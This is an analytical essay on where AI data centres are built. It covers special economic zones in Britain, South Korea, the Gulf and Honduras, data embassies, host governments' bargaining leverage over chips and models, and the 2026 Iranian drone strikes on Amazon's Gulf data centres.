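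An AI developer, however, can move its work without moving any machines, by copying a model to another data centre that has spare chips. Miners can't do this because their work consists of running the machines. AI data centres are harder to relocate than mines, but the models that run in them can be much easier to relocate. The comparison with mining therefore gives governments some reassurance about keeping data centres, but none about controlling the models.

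Selling to customers makes a ban harder to evade. The Bitcoin network pays whoever completes a block, wherever the machine is, so a miner can earn money in a country that forbids mining. A company that sells AI services to hospitals and banks has contracts, invoices and a public name. China's surviving miners are therefore a poor guide to how many commercial AI services would ignore a ban. They are more informative about what might happen with stolen or freely downloaded models, which people can run without selling anything.

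Three manufacturers make over 99 percent of crypto mining machines, so that market is at least as concentrated as the market for AI chips. This concentration didn't slow mining's move out of China, because miners elsewhere could still buy the machines. Concentrated supply helps a government only if it is willing to restrict sales, as the United States does with AI chips. An AI developer that moved to a country the United States hadn't approved for chip sales would have trouble equipping a large site there.

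The Cambridge map was least reliable just after the ban, because the ban gave miners a reason to hide their locations. A strict rule for AI could likewise make any register that depends on companies' own reports less reliable. Satellite images and power records would provide a check on the largest AI sites. But AI has no equivalent of Bitcoin's total hashrate, which anyone can estimate from the public record and which showed that most Chinese machines really had stopped.

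Crypto mining's effect on electricity bills and local businesses is probably the finding that applies best to AI data centres, because it depends on how much power a site takes from the grid, not on what its machines calculate. Benetton and colleagues mention a Norwegian ammunition maker that couldn't expand production in 2023 because a TikTok data centre was using so much of the local electricity. AI sites are often larger than crypto mines, though those that generate their own power strain the grid less.

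AI sites are also less flexible. Miners can switch off within moments when power is short, which AI data centres can't yet do, according to an executive at the mining-services company Luxor quoted by Philpot. Kazakhstan could cut off its miners for days with little harm to anyone else. Cutting off a data centre that served hospitals and banks would interrupt their work too.

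## What happens to regulation inside special economic zones?

To attract investment, many governments create special economic zones, small areas where some taxes, customs duties or regulations differ from those in the rest of the country. Britain and South Korea are creating zones for AI data centres, and Saudi Arabia has proposed letting foreign law apply inside some data centres in the country.

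The reported terms of the British and Korean zones offer faster permits and power connections but leave AI developers' legal obligations unchanged. A zone that can waive customs duties could in principle waive AI safety rules too. Older zones give more reason for worry, because governments have often enforced their rules poorly inside them, and Honduras faces a claim of more than $10 billion for trying to revoke a zone's privileges.

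### What zones change

UNCTAD's *Special Economic Zones*, a 2019 survey by the UN's trade and development agency, counted 5,383 zones in 147 economies, up from 79 zones in 29 economies in 1975. China had 2,543 of them, or 47 percent. UNCTAD's *The Sustainability Practices of Special Economic Zones* (2024) still uses this count and reports that zones continue to spread.

| What changes | How it works | Example |
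|---|---|---|
| Customs | Companies can bring in, store, process and re-export goods without paying import duty | Foreign-trade zones in the United States |
| Taxes | Companies or investors pay less tax, often for a fixed period | Opportunity Zones in poor American neighbourhoods |
| Planning and permits | Officials handle applications together or faster | AI Growth Zones in Britain |
| Labour law | Employers get more freedom over hours, hiring or unions | Bangladesh, which for years barred unions from its export zones |
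| Civil and commercial law | The zone has its own business law and courts | Dubai International Financial Centre |

Most zones combine several of these changes. Tax and customs changes are the most common, while few zones have their own legal system. Of the 127 zone laws that UNCTAD examined, 98 offered tax incentives and 94 offered a special customs regime. Only 33 gave investors extra legal protection, such as a promise not to seize their property.

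Zone laws can also impose duties on companies. In UNCTAD's survey, 38 percent of these laws set conditions for entry. Costa Rica requires an initial investment of at least $150,000, Djibouti requires 70 percent of the workforce to be local after five years, and North Macedonia expects high environmental standards. American and European proposals for AI zones with security requirements would work the same way.

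### Do zones attract new investment?

The amount of investment inside a zone is a poor measure of the zone's effect, because some companies would have invested anyway. Zones hold more than 80 percent of China's cumulative foreign investment, and UNCTAD cites World Bank research which found that the zones did increase foreign investment, apparently without pushing out Chinese investors. Colombia, by contrast, gives zone status to individual company sites, and many small domestic firms obtained it. These firms can collect the tax benefits without moving or building anything.

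UNCTAD also surveyed 120 government agencies that promote investment. Of these, 47 percent thought zones had significantly boosted foreign investment, while 30 percent thought zones had not attracted significantly more of it. The 30 percent figure is probably more informative, because the agencies had every reason to be positive.

Research on jobs is more rigorous, and its results are even weaker. *Do Special Economic Zones Boost Employment?* (Limosani, Millemaci et al., 2025) pools 851 estimates from 33 studies. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish studies that find an effect, which inflates the published average, it finds that zones' average effect on employment is close to zero, though developing countries saw significant gains. Zones don't seem to grow unusually fast either. UNCTAD describes a study of 346 zones in developing regions, which on average grew slightly more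 slowly than their national economies.

A near-zero effect on jobs matters less for an AI zone than for a garment zone, because nobody builds a data centre mainly for its permanent jobs. A bigger problem is that officials can choose a place where companies already planned to build, then credit the zone with the buildings.

Glancy, Kurtzman and Loewenstein (2026), in *CRE Development Potential and the Selection of Opportunity Zones*, measured how often this happened in the United States. A 2017 law let state governors choose up to a quarter of their eligible low-income neighbourhoods as zones where investors would pay less tax on capital gains. The Federal Reserve researchers had data on commercial building projects from when an architect began designing them, before any permit application, so they could see what developers had been planning before the governors chose.

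The chosen neighbourhoods later had 0.47 more construction projects each than eligible neighbourhoods that governors passed over. The gap fell to 0.17 once the researchers accounted for projects already in planning, so almost two-thirds of the zones' apparent success came from governors choosing places where more building was already planned. In a fuller model that also allows for advantages the planning data don't capture, the estimated increase in construction due to the zones is about 12 percent. Some of that could be building that developers would otherwise have done a few streets away.

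Georgia's evaluators reached a similar conclusion about its sales-tax exemption for data centres. Both findings concern American taxes. A zone that offers a quick grid connection may do more to attract data centres, given the cost of delay.

### Rules that exist but go unenforced

Export zones have had a bad reputation for their treatment of workers since governments began opening them in developing countries. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, concluded in 2017 that zones still had problems with the right to form unions, collective bargaining and equality between men and women, and that violations of rules on working hours and safety were also common. *Special Economic Zones*, a policy brief from the IGC, a development research centre, also describes labour abuse as a concern in many zones.

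After reviewing the laws, UNCTAD concluded that lax legal standards explain less and less of the labour abuse in zones. It cites the ILO's finding that most of the abuse comes from too little money and staff for labour inspection. Some governments are also lenient with companies in zones because they don't want to disrupt business. Workers in a zone can therefore be worse off than workers outside it even when they have the same legal rights.

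It is hard to know how much of this the zones themselves cause. Many zones host garment and electronics factories, which have similar problems elsewhere. UNCTAD notes that foreign-owned factories in zones tend to pay better and have higher safety standards than domestic firms outside them.

A zone can make enforcement easier, because an inspector can visit many sites in one place. UNCTAD makes this argument about pollution rules. More than half of the zones in one of its polls had environmental policies. AI data centres in a zone would also be easier to inspect, though an inspector would still need a legal right to see how customers use the chips.

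The best-known statistical evidence on enforcement in zones concerns counterfeit goods. *Trade in Counterfeit Goods And Free Trade Zones* (Wajsman, 2018) presents a study by the EU's Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) and the OECD that combined a database of free-trade zones with estimates of the value of each economy's counterfeit exports. The study drew on half a million customs seizures, according to Just Style's *Free trade zones used to traffic counterfeit goods*.

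The study covers 2011 to 2013 and controls for each economy's total exports, income per person, corruption and bureaucracy, and for changes that affected every country in a given year. An additional free-trade zone was associated with a 5.9 percent increase in the value of fake exports. A 1 percent rise in the number of firms in zones was associated with a 0.29 percent increase, and a 1 percent rise in the number of workers with a 0.21 percent increase.

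Wajsman, who was the EUIPO's chief economist, concludes that zones significantly affect the trade in fakes, but the study's design is too weak to show that. The zone figures in the published equation don't change from year to year, so the study can only compare countries that have many zones with countries that have few, not track a country's fake exports after a zone opens. Countries with busy ports and a lot of light manufacturing may have both more zones and more fake exports. The 5.9 percent figure also doesn't hold for large numbers of zones, because compounding it over 100 zones would imply a 300-fold increase.

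A causal link between free-trade zones and illicit trade is still plausible, because a smuggler in a lightly supervised zone can repackage goods and disguise where they came from. In 2025 the OECD again blamed a lack of monitoring, oversight and transparency for illicit trade through many free-trade zones. Selling counterfeits is illegal in these zones too, but customs officers see less of what happens there.

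For AI, this suggests that a zone could weaken safety rules without any formal exemption, because officials whose main task is to keep investors happy may not check compliance carefully. The risk would be greatest for rules that require site visits to enforce, such as those on the physical security of model weights.

### Honduras tries to close its zones

Honduras let zones change much more of its law than most countries do. A 2013 law allowed "zones for employment and economic development" (ZEDEs) to write their own business regulations, set their own taxes and run their own courts, although Honduran criminal law still applied. The best known is Próspera, on the Caribbean island of Roatán, which is backed by Silicon Valley investors. Companies there can choose to follow the regulations of one of several dozen approved countries, or propose their own. One company has used this freedom to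 sell an experimental gene therapy that American regulators haven't approved. So a zone can relax safety rules if its founding law is broad enough.

The Honduran congress repealed the law in April 2022, and in September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled the zones unconstitutional. By then Próspera's American parent company had already taken Honduras to ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, under a trade agreement between the United States and Central America. The company argues that Honduras promised 50 years of legal stability. El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) puts the claim at about $10.7 billion, nearly a third of Honduras's annual GDP.

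Honduras left ICSID in August 2024, but leaving doesn't cancel cases already under way. It rejoined on 16 August 2026, hoping to attract foreign investment, according to El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto* (2026). Cruz (2026), in *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026*, reported in September that the zones remained legally void. But Próspera has kept operating, and in June El Mostrador described it as consolidating its hold on territory in Roatán.

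The tribunal may reject the claim or award far less than the amount sought. Even so, a claim this large gives a small country a strong reason to settle, and other governments watching the case may decide to leave their own zones alone.

A stabilisation clause is a promise that later laws won't harm an investor. Countries other than Honduras have them too. UNCTAD gives the examples of Turkmenistan, whose zone law guarantees that future changes in regulation won't hurt investors in the zones, and Laos, where zone law can prevail over conflicting national laws. A foreign company can sometimes bring a treaty claim without being in a zone, but a written promise makes its case easier to argue.

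These clauses could matter more for AI than for most industries, because governments are still writing the safety rules. A host government that promised in 2026 to freeze the law for a data centre might exempt it from duties that nobody had yet drafted. The government can avoid this by excluding safety and security laws from the promise before signing the agreement. The reported terms of the British and Korean zones do not freeze the law in this way.

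### Britain's AI Growth Zones

OECD's *AI Growth Zones* (2026) describes the British zones as designated regions for speeding up the construction of data centres and other AI infrastructure. The five zones are Culham in Oxfordshire, the North East of England, North Wales, South Wales, and Lanarkshire in Scotland. Unlike Próspera, they have no separate courts, business law or regulator. Their main benefits are help with planning and grid connections, and the government's delivery plan of November 2025 also promised cheaper electricity in some regions.

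Even the planning changes vary across Britain. Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?* explains that the plan sets out specific reforms for English planning authorities, but in Scotland and Wales the government has only committed to working with the devolved administrations.

It isn't clear how much investment the zones have added. When the government announced the North East zone in September 2025, it said the zone was set to attract up to £20 billion. The campaign group Spotlight on Corruption used a freedom of information request to find the source of that figure for its October 2026 report, *Zoned Out*. The technology department replied that it was an estimate of the additional investment needed to use the site's electricity supply (EuropeanPowell, 2026, *Zoned by the Applicants*); no company had committed the money.

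The region's ten large data centres had already received planning permission in March 2025, six months before the announcement, and companies had no plans for others. EuropeanPowell, a blogger who advised on the report, concludes that the designation added nothing in practice. That goes a little too far, since a site with permission can still benefit from a faster grid connection or cheaper power. But the sites didn't get permission because of the zone. The governors who chose America's Opportunity Zones similarly picked places where developers were already planning to build.

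The government announced 5,000 jobs for the North East and later acknowledged that the estimate came from the data centres' developer. It then scaled that estimate down to get 3,400 jobs for Lanarkshire. A minister's breakdown for the North East gave 1,600 direct jobs, 1,200 of them in construction, which leaves 400 permanent jobs, or about 40 at each data centre.

The report also counted who met ministers about data centres between July 2024 and June 2026. Businesses made up 79.3 percent of the organisations. Ministers met two community groups, both after the government had decided to designate their areas. No environmental group met a minister or top official while the government was developing the policy. Ministers who hear almost entirely from companies are unlikely to be asked for conditions that would cost those companies money, though the meeting record doesn't prove that the policy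 is bad.

Zone status in Britain doesn't change the rules for AI models, so a developer that trains a model at Culham gets no exemption it wouldn't get in London. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested advanced models under agreements with their developers, and those agreements don't depend on where a data centre is.

### South Korea's data-centre zones

South Korea's zones will have a firmer legal basis under the AI Data Centre Special Act, which takes effect on 10 March 2027. The government plans to designate the first zones in the first half of that year. A draft decree published on 20 November 2026 sets out many of the details and is open for public comment until 30 December.

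The main concession is a lighter version of the review that large electricity users must pass before signing a power contract. According to *Korea's 50 MW grid pass for AI data centres* (Sean, 2026), sites in the zones will skip the non-technical part of this review but must still pass the technical part, which tests whether the local network can carry the load. Any AI data centre outside the Seoul region can skip the whole review if it contracts for 50 megawatts or less, whether or not it is in a zone.

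The technical part stops most projects. Between August 2024 and March 2026, 522 projects in the Seoul region applied for a first technical review. Officials judged that the grid couldn't supply 279 of them, and only ten cleared the main review. A zone would not have helped the projects that failed because the grid lacked capacity.

Permits should also come faster. The ministry in charge will bundle the applications, with deadlines of 7 days to forward a file, 10 days for other agencies to reply, and 30 days to finish. Sean cites an industry estimate that a year's delay costs about 11 percent of the price of building a data centre, so these deadlines could save a lot of money if officials meet them.

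To receive the zone's benefits, which include lower government charges, an operator will need a plan for sharing the gains with local people. *AI데이터센터 인허가 일괄처리…내년 상반기 ‘AIDC 특구’ 지정* (송, 2026), a report in the newspaper *Busan Ilbo*, also reports that South Korea currently has no rule requiring operators to consult residents. The government intends to issue guidelines on consultation. It also plans to exclude server rooms and cooling equipment when calculating how much parking a building must provide.

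South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of compute to assess and manage the risks. A special zone could in theory have relaxed these duties, but the reported zone rules cover electricity, buildings and permits and do not change them. The Ministry of Science and ICT is responsible for promoting the data centres and for enforcing the Act, so the same officials may have to investigate companies they worked hard to attract. The labour record suggests that this conflict of interest is a more realistic danger than a written exemption.

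### Free zones in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates has dozens of free zones. Most offer customs, tax and ownership benefits, but its two financial free zones, the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) and the Abu Dhabi Global Market, go further. A 2004 federal law lets them replace the country's civil and commercial law with their own. Each has its own regulator and English-language courts. Federal criminal law still applies, including the law on money laundering.

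The DIFC has its own data-protection law, and in 2023 it issued a regulation on how AI and other autonomous systems process personal data. Companies must tell people when they use such a system, and must meet further requirements for high-risk uses. The rest of the country had no equivalent at the time, which shows that a zone's rules can be stricter than those outside it. But the regulation only protects personal data, and wouldn't require a developer to test whether a model could help somebody build a weapon.

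Whether the DIFC's data-protection law applies to a company also depends more on where the company is registered than on where its machines are. A company incorporated in the DIFC must follow the law even when it processes data elsewhere. So the legal status of the land under a data centre may be a poor guide to which data law applies to the companies that use the centre.

As of 2025, the UAE had no general AI safety statute for a free zone to waive. The tightest controls on a large AI site there are the conditions the US government attaches to its chip licences, which an Emirati free zone cannot relax.

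### Data embassies

A data embassy is a data centre, or part of one, that the host government agrees to treat as subject to another country's law. Estonia set up the first in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement. Estonia keeps copies of essential state records there so its government can keep working after an invasion or a cyberattack. Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's permission.

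Other governments have since tried to use the idea to attract business. In 2018 Bahrain passed a law under which foreign customers' data in its data centres can remain subject to the law of the customers' own countries. In 2023 India offered to host data embassies in GIFT City, its international financial zone.

Saudi Arabia's proposal is the most ambitious because it covers AI services as well as stored data. Its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation in April 2025. The draft has three versions of the arrangement:

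- In a private hub, a foreign government has a data centre for its own use, under its own law.
- In an extended hub, a company runs the data centre and serves other customers, under the law of a foreign government that has made an agreement with Saudi Arabia.
- In a virtual hub, an ordinary provider hosts customers' data under the law of a foreign state that Saudi Arabia has approved, and Saudi courts help to enforce that state's orders.

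The consultation closed in May 2025, and any final law may differ from this draft.

If the developer of Heron, the hypothetical American model, placed a copy in an extended hub under American law, Saudi Arabia would give up most of its authority over what the model did there. But American and European law would still apply to the developer, so the overall loss of oversight would be small.

The risk is greater if the foreign state has no safety rules, or has rules that apply only on its own territory. Saudi Arabia, which would control the site, would have agreed not to apply its law there, and the foreign government would have no inspectors nearby to exercise its legal authority. A virtual hub could be worse, because a provider might choose the least strict law on the approved list. The two governments could prevent this by writing safety duties and a right of inspection into their agreement.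 Estonia and Luxembourg didn't need such terms because a backup of the land register poses little risk.

### Do these zones exempt AI from safety law?

| Arrangement | What it relaxes | What stays in force | Who enforces | Is an AI safety rule affected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Growth Zones | Planning, grid access and some electricity costs | Data-protection, environmental and workplace law | Planning authorities and the usual national regulators | No |
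| South Korea's AI data-centre zones (from 2027) | Non-technical grid review, permit procedures and some charges | Technical grid review and the AI Basic Act | Mainly the Ministry of Science and ICT | No |
| UAE financial free zones | Federal civil and commercial law | Federal criminal law and US chip-licence conditions | The zones' own regulators and courts, and federal authorities | No general AI safety law to relax as of 2025; the DIFC added a rule on AI and personal data |
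| Saudi Arabia's draft AI hubs (April 2025) | Saudi law over data and services in the hub | The foreign state's law | The foreign state, with Saudi help | Possibly: future Saudi AI rules might not apply |

The terms of the British and Korean zones therefore give little support to the fear that AI developers could use a zone to escape safety law. Governments there are competing on speed and power supply, and an exemption from safety law would be worth little to a developer that has to meet the same duties wherever it trains its models. The Saudi draft comes closest to what critics fear, though it would still apply another country's law in place of Saudi law.

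This could change if governments begin to regulate AI through its hardware. The record-keeping and customer checks that Heim and colleagues propose, for example, would bind the data centre's operator, so a zone could easily waive them. A country that adopted such rules would need to state that they also apply inside its zones.

### Should data centres have zones at all?

The campaign against data-centre zones in the United States is mostly about money and local control. *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (Brennan and Finn, 2025), written for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, sets out ways for states and towns to slow or stop construction. One part of it, *Oppose State “Special Economic Zones”*, notes that AI companies, including OpenAI, and some states have promoted zones as a way to build data centres faster. It objects that zones give companies lucrative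 tax breaks without making them accountable to the community, and that residents rarely see the benefits.

AI Now Institute's *Prohibit the Application of Existing Special Economic Zones to Data Center Development* also proposes that states exclude data centres from the zones they already have. Where that isn't possible, the institute's *Investigate and Improve Locally Specific Terms* recommends giving local governments full power to approve or refuse each project. They could then bargain for conditions, such as regular payments in place of the taxes a company avoids. AI Now considers this second-best because the payments usually come to much less than the tax.

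Promoters reply that without faster planning and more power, the investment will go elsewhere. City AM reports that techUK, the British technology trade association, warned that the country could lose billions of pounds of AI investment unless the government removes obstacles to building data centres. South Korean companies made a similar case to their parliament in July, according to 안 (2026), in *AI 데이터센터 키우려면…산업계 "세액공제 늘리고 인허가 빨라져야" [현장]*. A Samsung SDS executive wanted the government to prepare gigawatt-scale clusters in each region, so that companies wouldn't each have to find land and electricity. Others wanted tax credits, quicker permits and faster write-offs for servers. The reported requests did not include relief from AI safety rules.

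Georgia's experience supports AI Now's argument about tax, and the *World Development Report 2026* (2026) warns that generous incentives for AI investment could set off a race to the bottom. The promoters have a stronger case on speed. However, TechUK represents companies that would benefit, and companies can easily threaten to invest elsewhere.

A zone could offer prepared land and a quick grid connection and still charge full taxes. That would address AI Now's complaint about lost revenue, but not its objections to pollution, higher electricity bills and the loss of local control. Local control is the hardest of these to settle, because a town that can refuse a project or negotiate better terms can also delay it by a year.

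## How much power does hosting give a government, and when?

A government that has let a data centre open can still inspect it, tax it, withdraw its licence, cut off its power and, in extreme cases, seize it. These powers work well against the operator, which has property in the country, but less well against a developer that can run the same model in another country. The government has the most leverage when the chips are new and the companies using them have no spare capacity elsewhere.

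### The case for host leverage

Phillips-Robins and colleagues at Carnegie make the fullest case that hosting matters. A government that hosts AI compute can require cloud companies to take local partners, keep certain data in the country and pay tax there. They also expect countries that provide the machines to have substantial influence over which safety tests developers must run.

They compare hosts with the oil exporters in OPEC and argue that even a single-digit share of the world's AI compute could give its host influence if the host could credibly threaten to take it offline. One very large site might be enough. By Epoch AI's figures, the roughly one million H100-equivalents at Abilene equal about 5 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, though that total is rising fast.

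Comparing host governments to oil producers overstates the hosts' power. An OPEC member owns its oil and can sell next year what it holds back today, but a government that switches off a data centre usually doesn't own the chips, and nobody can sell the lost computing time later. The government could probably do this only once, because companies would put their next chips in another country.

The Brookings paper is more concerned with the host's legal powers. Local law may let a government compel a company to disclose data or change how it operates, and even close allies' laws don't always suit American interests. The paper also compares AI compute with chipmaking in Taiwan, because the United States might have to take on new commitments to defend foreign training sites if it came to depend on them. The paper opens a nine-month research project, so it doesn't estimate how large these risks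 are.

Cutting off electricity may be the quickest way for a host government to exert control over a site. Emirati officials can already tell state-owned utilities to put AI sites first, so they could presumably also tell them to disconnect one. A site with its own gas turbines is harder to cut off, though it still needs fuel.

### What the host doesn't control

Phillips-Robins and colleagues concede that a Microsoft data centre in Kenya would still be largely foreign-run. The building is in the host country, but foreign companies employ the engineers and control the models and updates, and another government may control the supply of chips.

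*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty (jurisdiction and formal ownership) from operational sovereignty (the ability to see what a system is doing, make decisions about it and carry them out). If the UAE wanted to regulate Heron, the hypothetical American model with a copy in Abu Dhabi, it would have legal authority over the machines but might have no officials who could tell what those machines were running.

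Seizing the site wouldn't solve this. The government would get the chips, and possibly a copy of Heron if it could break the encryption, but the developer would stop sending updates and the United States could stop sending chips. A copper mine can go on earning for decades after a government takes it, but an AI chip loses much of its earning power in a few years.

### The obsolescing bargain

Economists have studied this kind of contest since at least 1971, when Raymond Vernon described the "obsolescing bargain" in his book *Sovereignty at Bay*. Before a foreign company invests, it can choose between countries, so a government has to offer it good terms. Once the company has paid for a mine or a refinery, it can't move it, so the government can raise taxes, add conditions or take the business over. The government's bargaining position may keep improving, because high profits make the original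 terms look too generous and local companies learn to do the same work.

Vernon's theory fitted the wave of nationalisations in the early 1970s, but *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) reviews much evidence that companies can protect themselves. When Chile nationalised two American copper companies, Kennecott got nearly full compensation because it had built alliances inside and outside the country, while Anaconda, which had no allies in Chile, got nothing. In Canada, foreign oil companies defeated the National Energy Program by enlisting the US government, cancelling new investments and moving their drilling rigs abroad.

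The theory fits manufacturing less well, especially in high technology. A study of India from 1973 to 1985 found that companies with more advanced technology and larger investments were better at keeping their original terms over the long run. In Mexico, the government's position was strongest at the start, because foreign carmakers wanted to enter its market. The carmakers gained power after they built close ties with local suppliers and customers, and the promise of more technology kept the government interested.

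Eden and colleagues report that most scholars in their field thought the theory had outlived its usefulness. Eden and colleagues would keep its basic logic, that the result depends on each side's goals, resources and constraints, but drop the assumption that power always moves to the host. In their version, companies and governments bargain repeatedly over many policies.

International law has also made it harder for a host to change the terms later. *Obsolescence of the Obsolescing Bargain* argues that investment treaties now protect companies that don't want to renegotiate, so a government has to get the first contract right, including its provisions for future events. Próspera's claim against Honduras shows how expensive it can be to get this wrong.

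### New chips reopen the bargain

An AI data centre's building and grid connection can't be moved, but its computing equipment, mostly chips, can. That equipment accounts for about 80 percent of the capital cost. At roughly $40 million per megawatt, a 100-megawatt site would cost about $4 billion, of which about $3.2 billion would be movable equipment.

Moving the chips is harder than moving Canadian drilling rigs. The host controls customs and could refuse to let the chips leave. The company would also need another building with liquid cooling and enough power, and it might need American permission to take the chips to a new country.

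In any case, the host government's leverage over the chips weakens as they age. Companies replace them every three to six years, according to the investment firm New Street Research, cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Each time, the company can choose where to put the new chips, and the government has to attract the investment again. But the government keeps some leverage because the host country still has a building with a working power connection, which may be hard to find elsewhere.

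A company with enough warning can avoid most of that difficulty by building a second site while the old chips are still earning money, then installing the next generation there. So a rule announced three years ahead gives the host less leverage over an existing site than a sudden one does, though sudden rules may deter future investors.

### What would it cost to leave?

A host government could have a lot of leverage over a data center's owner because moving would interrupt the owner's revenue. In the Carnegie model, a new 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. If the owner had to move and the move took six months, it would lose about $1.2 billion in revenue. It would save less than 5 percent of that, or under $60 million, on electricity.

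This is about twice what a year's construction delay costs in the same model. A delayed project mostly earns its money later, while a company that shuts down a running site has already paid for chips that lose value while idle.

A company will probably obey a rule that costs less than leaving. If testing and reporting cost $50 million a year, they would cost $200 million over the chips' four-year life, and the company would have little reason to move. A rule that cut the site's revenue by a quarter would cost $600 million in the first year, and leaving might soon be cheaper.

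The $1.2 billion figure applies if all work stops during the move, but companies with idle chips elsewhere can transfer some of that work at once. The table shows the revenue lost in six months, assuming the site earns $50 million a month once its chips are old.

| Share of work moved at once | New chips, $200 million a month | Old chips, $50 million a month |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.2 billion | $300 million |
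| Half | $600 million | $150 million |
| 90 percent | $120 million | $30 million |

The host can therefore threaten a loss four times as large when the chips are new, and a company that can move 90 percent of the work has only a tenth as much to lose as one that can move none. Obeying a rule that costs $200 million would be cheaper than escaping it in the top row, but more expensive in the bottom row.

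Large companies may be able to shift work away from a site more easily than the current shortage suggests. Under the Carnegie model's assumption that chips are busy 70 percent of the time, a company with ten identical sites would have enough idle time at nine of them to do the tenth site's work almost four times over. In practice, it needs much of that idle time when demand is high, and a training run can't use short, scattered periods. Cruzes rates training as the hardest AI work to move. It rates inference as moderately easy to move because a company can run copies of a model in several places.

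These losses also fall mainly on the operator that sells the computing, while a safety rule usually binds the developer. A developer with a long contract might have to keep paying for a site it couldn't use. One with a short contract could rent elsewhere and leave the operator with the loss. The operator would then have a strong reason to press the developer to comply, but it couldn't run the developer's safety tests itself.

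### What the United States got from the Gulf

In May 2025 the United States and the UAE agreed on a one-gigawatt AI data centre in Abu Dhabi, the first part of a planned five-gigawatt campus. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) says the project will meet "robust US security standards".

According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 will build the whole campus, but only large American cloud companies and other approved providers may use the computing power. The two governments will work together on checking customers' identities.

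The UAE also agreed to bring its national-security regulations closer to American ones and to stop anyone diverting American technology, according to the White House statement in KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. It must invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. In return, sources told Reuters, it might be able to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year.

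These terms almost reverse Vernon's theory, in which a foreign company invests in property that the host government can then threaten. In Abu Dhabi, an Emirati company is building the part that can't move, and Emirati money is also going into American data centres, where the US government is the host. If the two governments fell out, the UAE could have an empty campus at home and investments under American control abroad. The power supply adds to the risk. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, reports that the full campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the country's current demand.

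Chip supply gives Washington continuing influence. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (Al Otaiba, 2025) reports that Washington authorised exports to the UAE in November 2025. The U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.S.-U.A.E. AI Collaboration Leaps Forward* adds that the Bureau of Industry and Security would monitor the companies' compliance on an ongoing basis.

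A July 2026 US rule made it easier to export AI chips, but only to buyers on an approved list. The list includes G42, its affiliate Core42, and American companies such as Amazon, Apple and xAI (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). Emirati government agencies also qualify, but state-owned companies don't qualify automatically.

Steptoe notes that the approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless the bureau decides otherwise. By then the two companies must "become U.S. companies" or apply again, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't define what becoming a US company means. If it means moving their legal home to the United States, the UAE would lose its claim to regulate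 its leading AI company by nationality and would have to rely on its authority over activity in its territory.

Brookings says Washington also announced an agreement on AI data centres with Saudi Arabia in May 2025, and the Commerce Department has promised to keep supporting exports of American AI technology there. Morgan Lewis expects the Emirati rule to be the template if other Gulf states get similar treatment. Saudi Arabia might then also host the machines while Washington decides who may receive them.

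The UAE has some bargaining power. American companies want its capital and its fast electricity connections, and the July rule credits it with helping the United States against Iran. So far the UAE has used this leverage to get more chips. The reported terms show how much a chip supplier can demand from a host. They don't require developers to test their models or report incidents, so they offer very little evidence of what a host can demand from a developer.

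### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE, and another landed near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. In a statement reported by Fortune (2026), AWS said the strikes damaged the buildings, cut their power, and in some places led to water damage from fire-suppression systems. The Uptime Institute, a data-centre research body, called the attack the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*).

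Iran struck again later in March and in early April. Amazon stopped billing for the affected services and urged customers to move to other regions (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*). In September, Amazon said it couldn't restore its Bahrain facility or one of its three groups of data centres in the UAE (Hindustan Times, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*, 2026).

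A host government can offer low taxes, quick permits and stable laws, but it can't guarantee that another country won't attack. Brookings says negotiated agreements can't guarantee this either, and that reinforced buildings and air defences are expensive and may not stop repeated waves of cheap drones. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they attacked Amazon because it supported the American military, so an operator's nationality can make a site a target.

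Investors have noticed the risk. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that war insurance in the Gulf became 19 times as expensive, at $5 million for $100 million of cover. In their model, a UAE site would be worth 1.7 percent less than an American one if the war delayed Emirati projects by six months, raised construction costs by a tenth and added a modest insurance premium. A loss that small wouldn't end the building boom, but it would leave the UAE less room to impose costly rules.

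The strikes also provide some evidence on how easily customers can leave. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports Amazon's statement that most customers had resumed operations in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. Customers who had kept everything in the destroyed UAE zone couldn't get it back.

This fits the idea that work can continue after a building is lost, and there was no time to prepare. But these were mostly ordinary cloud services at an operator with data centres around the world. A developer that lost a gigawatt of new AI chips would have much more trouble replacing them. The chief executive of one Amazon partner told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce AI inference capacity is.

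### Three hosts compared

The United States, the UAE and Finland all host data centres, but the value of hosting differs between them. Finland is the small European country in the Carnegie model, where it has quick permits and a power system built around large wind farms.

| | United States | UAE | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main developers | American | Mostly foreign | Mostly foreign |
| Chip supply | Controls exports of leading chips | Depends on US approval | Depends on foreign suppliers |
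| Power for the site | Grid or on-site gas, under state and federal rules | State-owned utilities | Grid with much wind power, some congested lines |
| Domestic market | Very large | Small | Small, but part of the EU |
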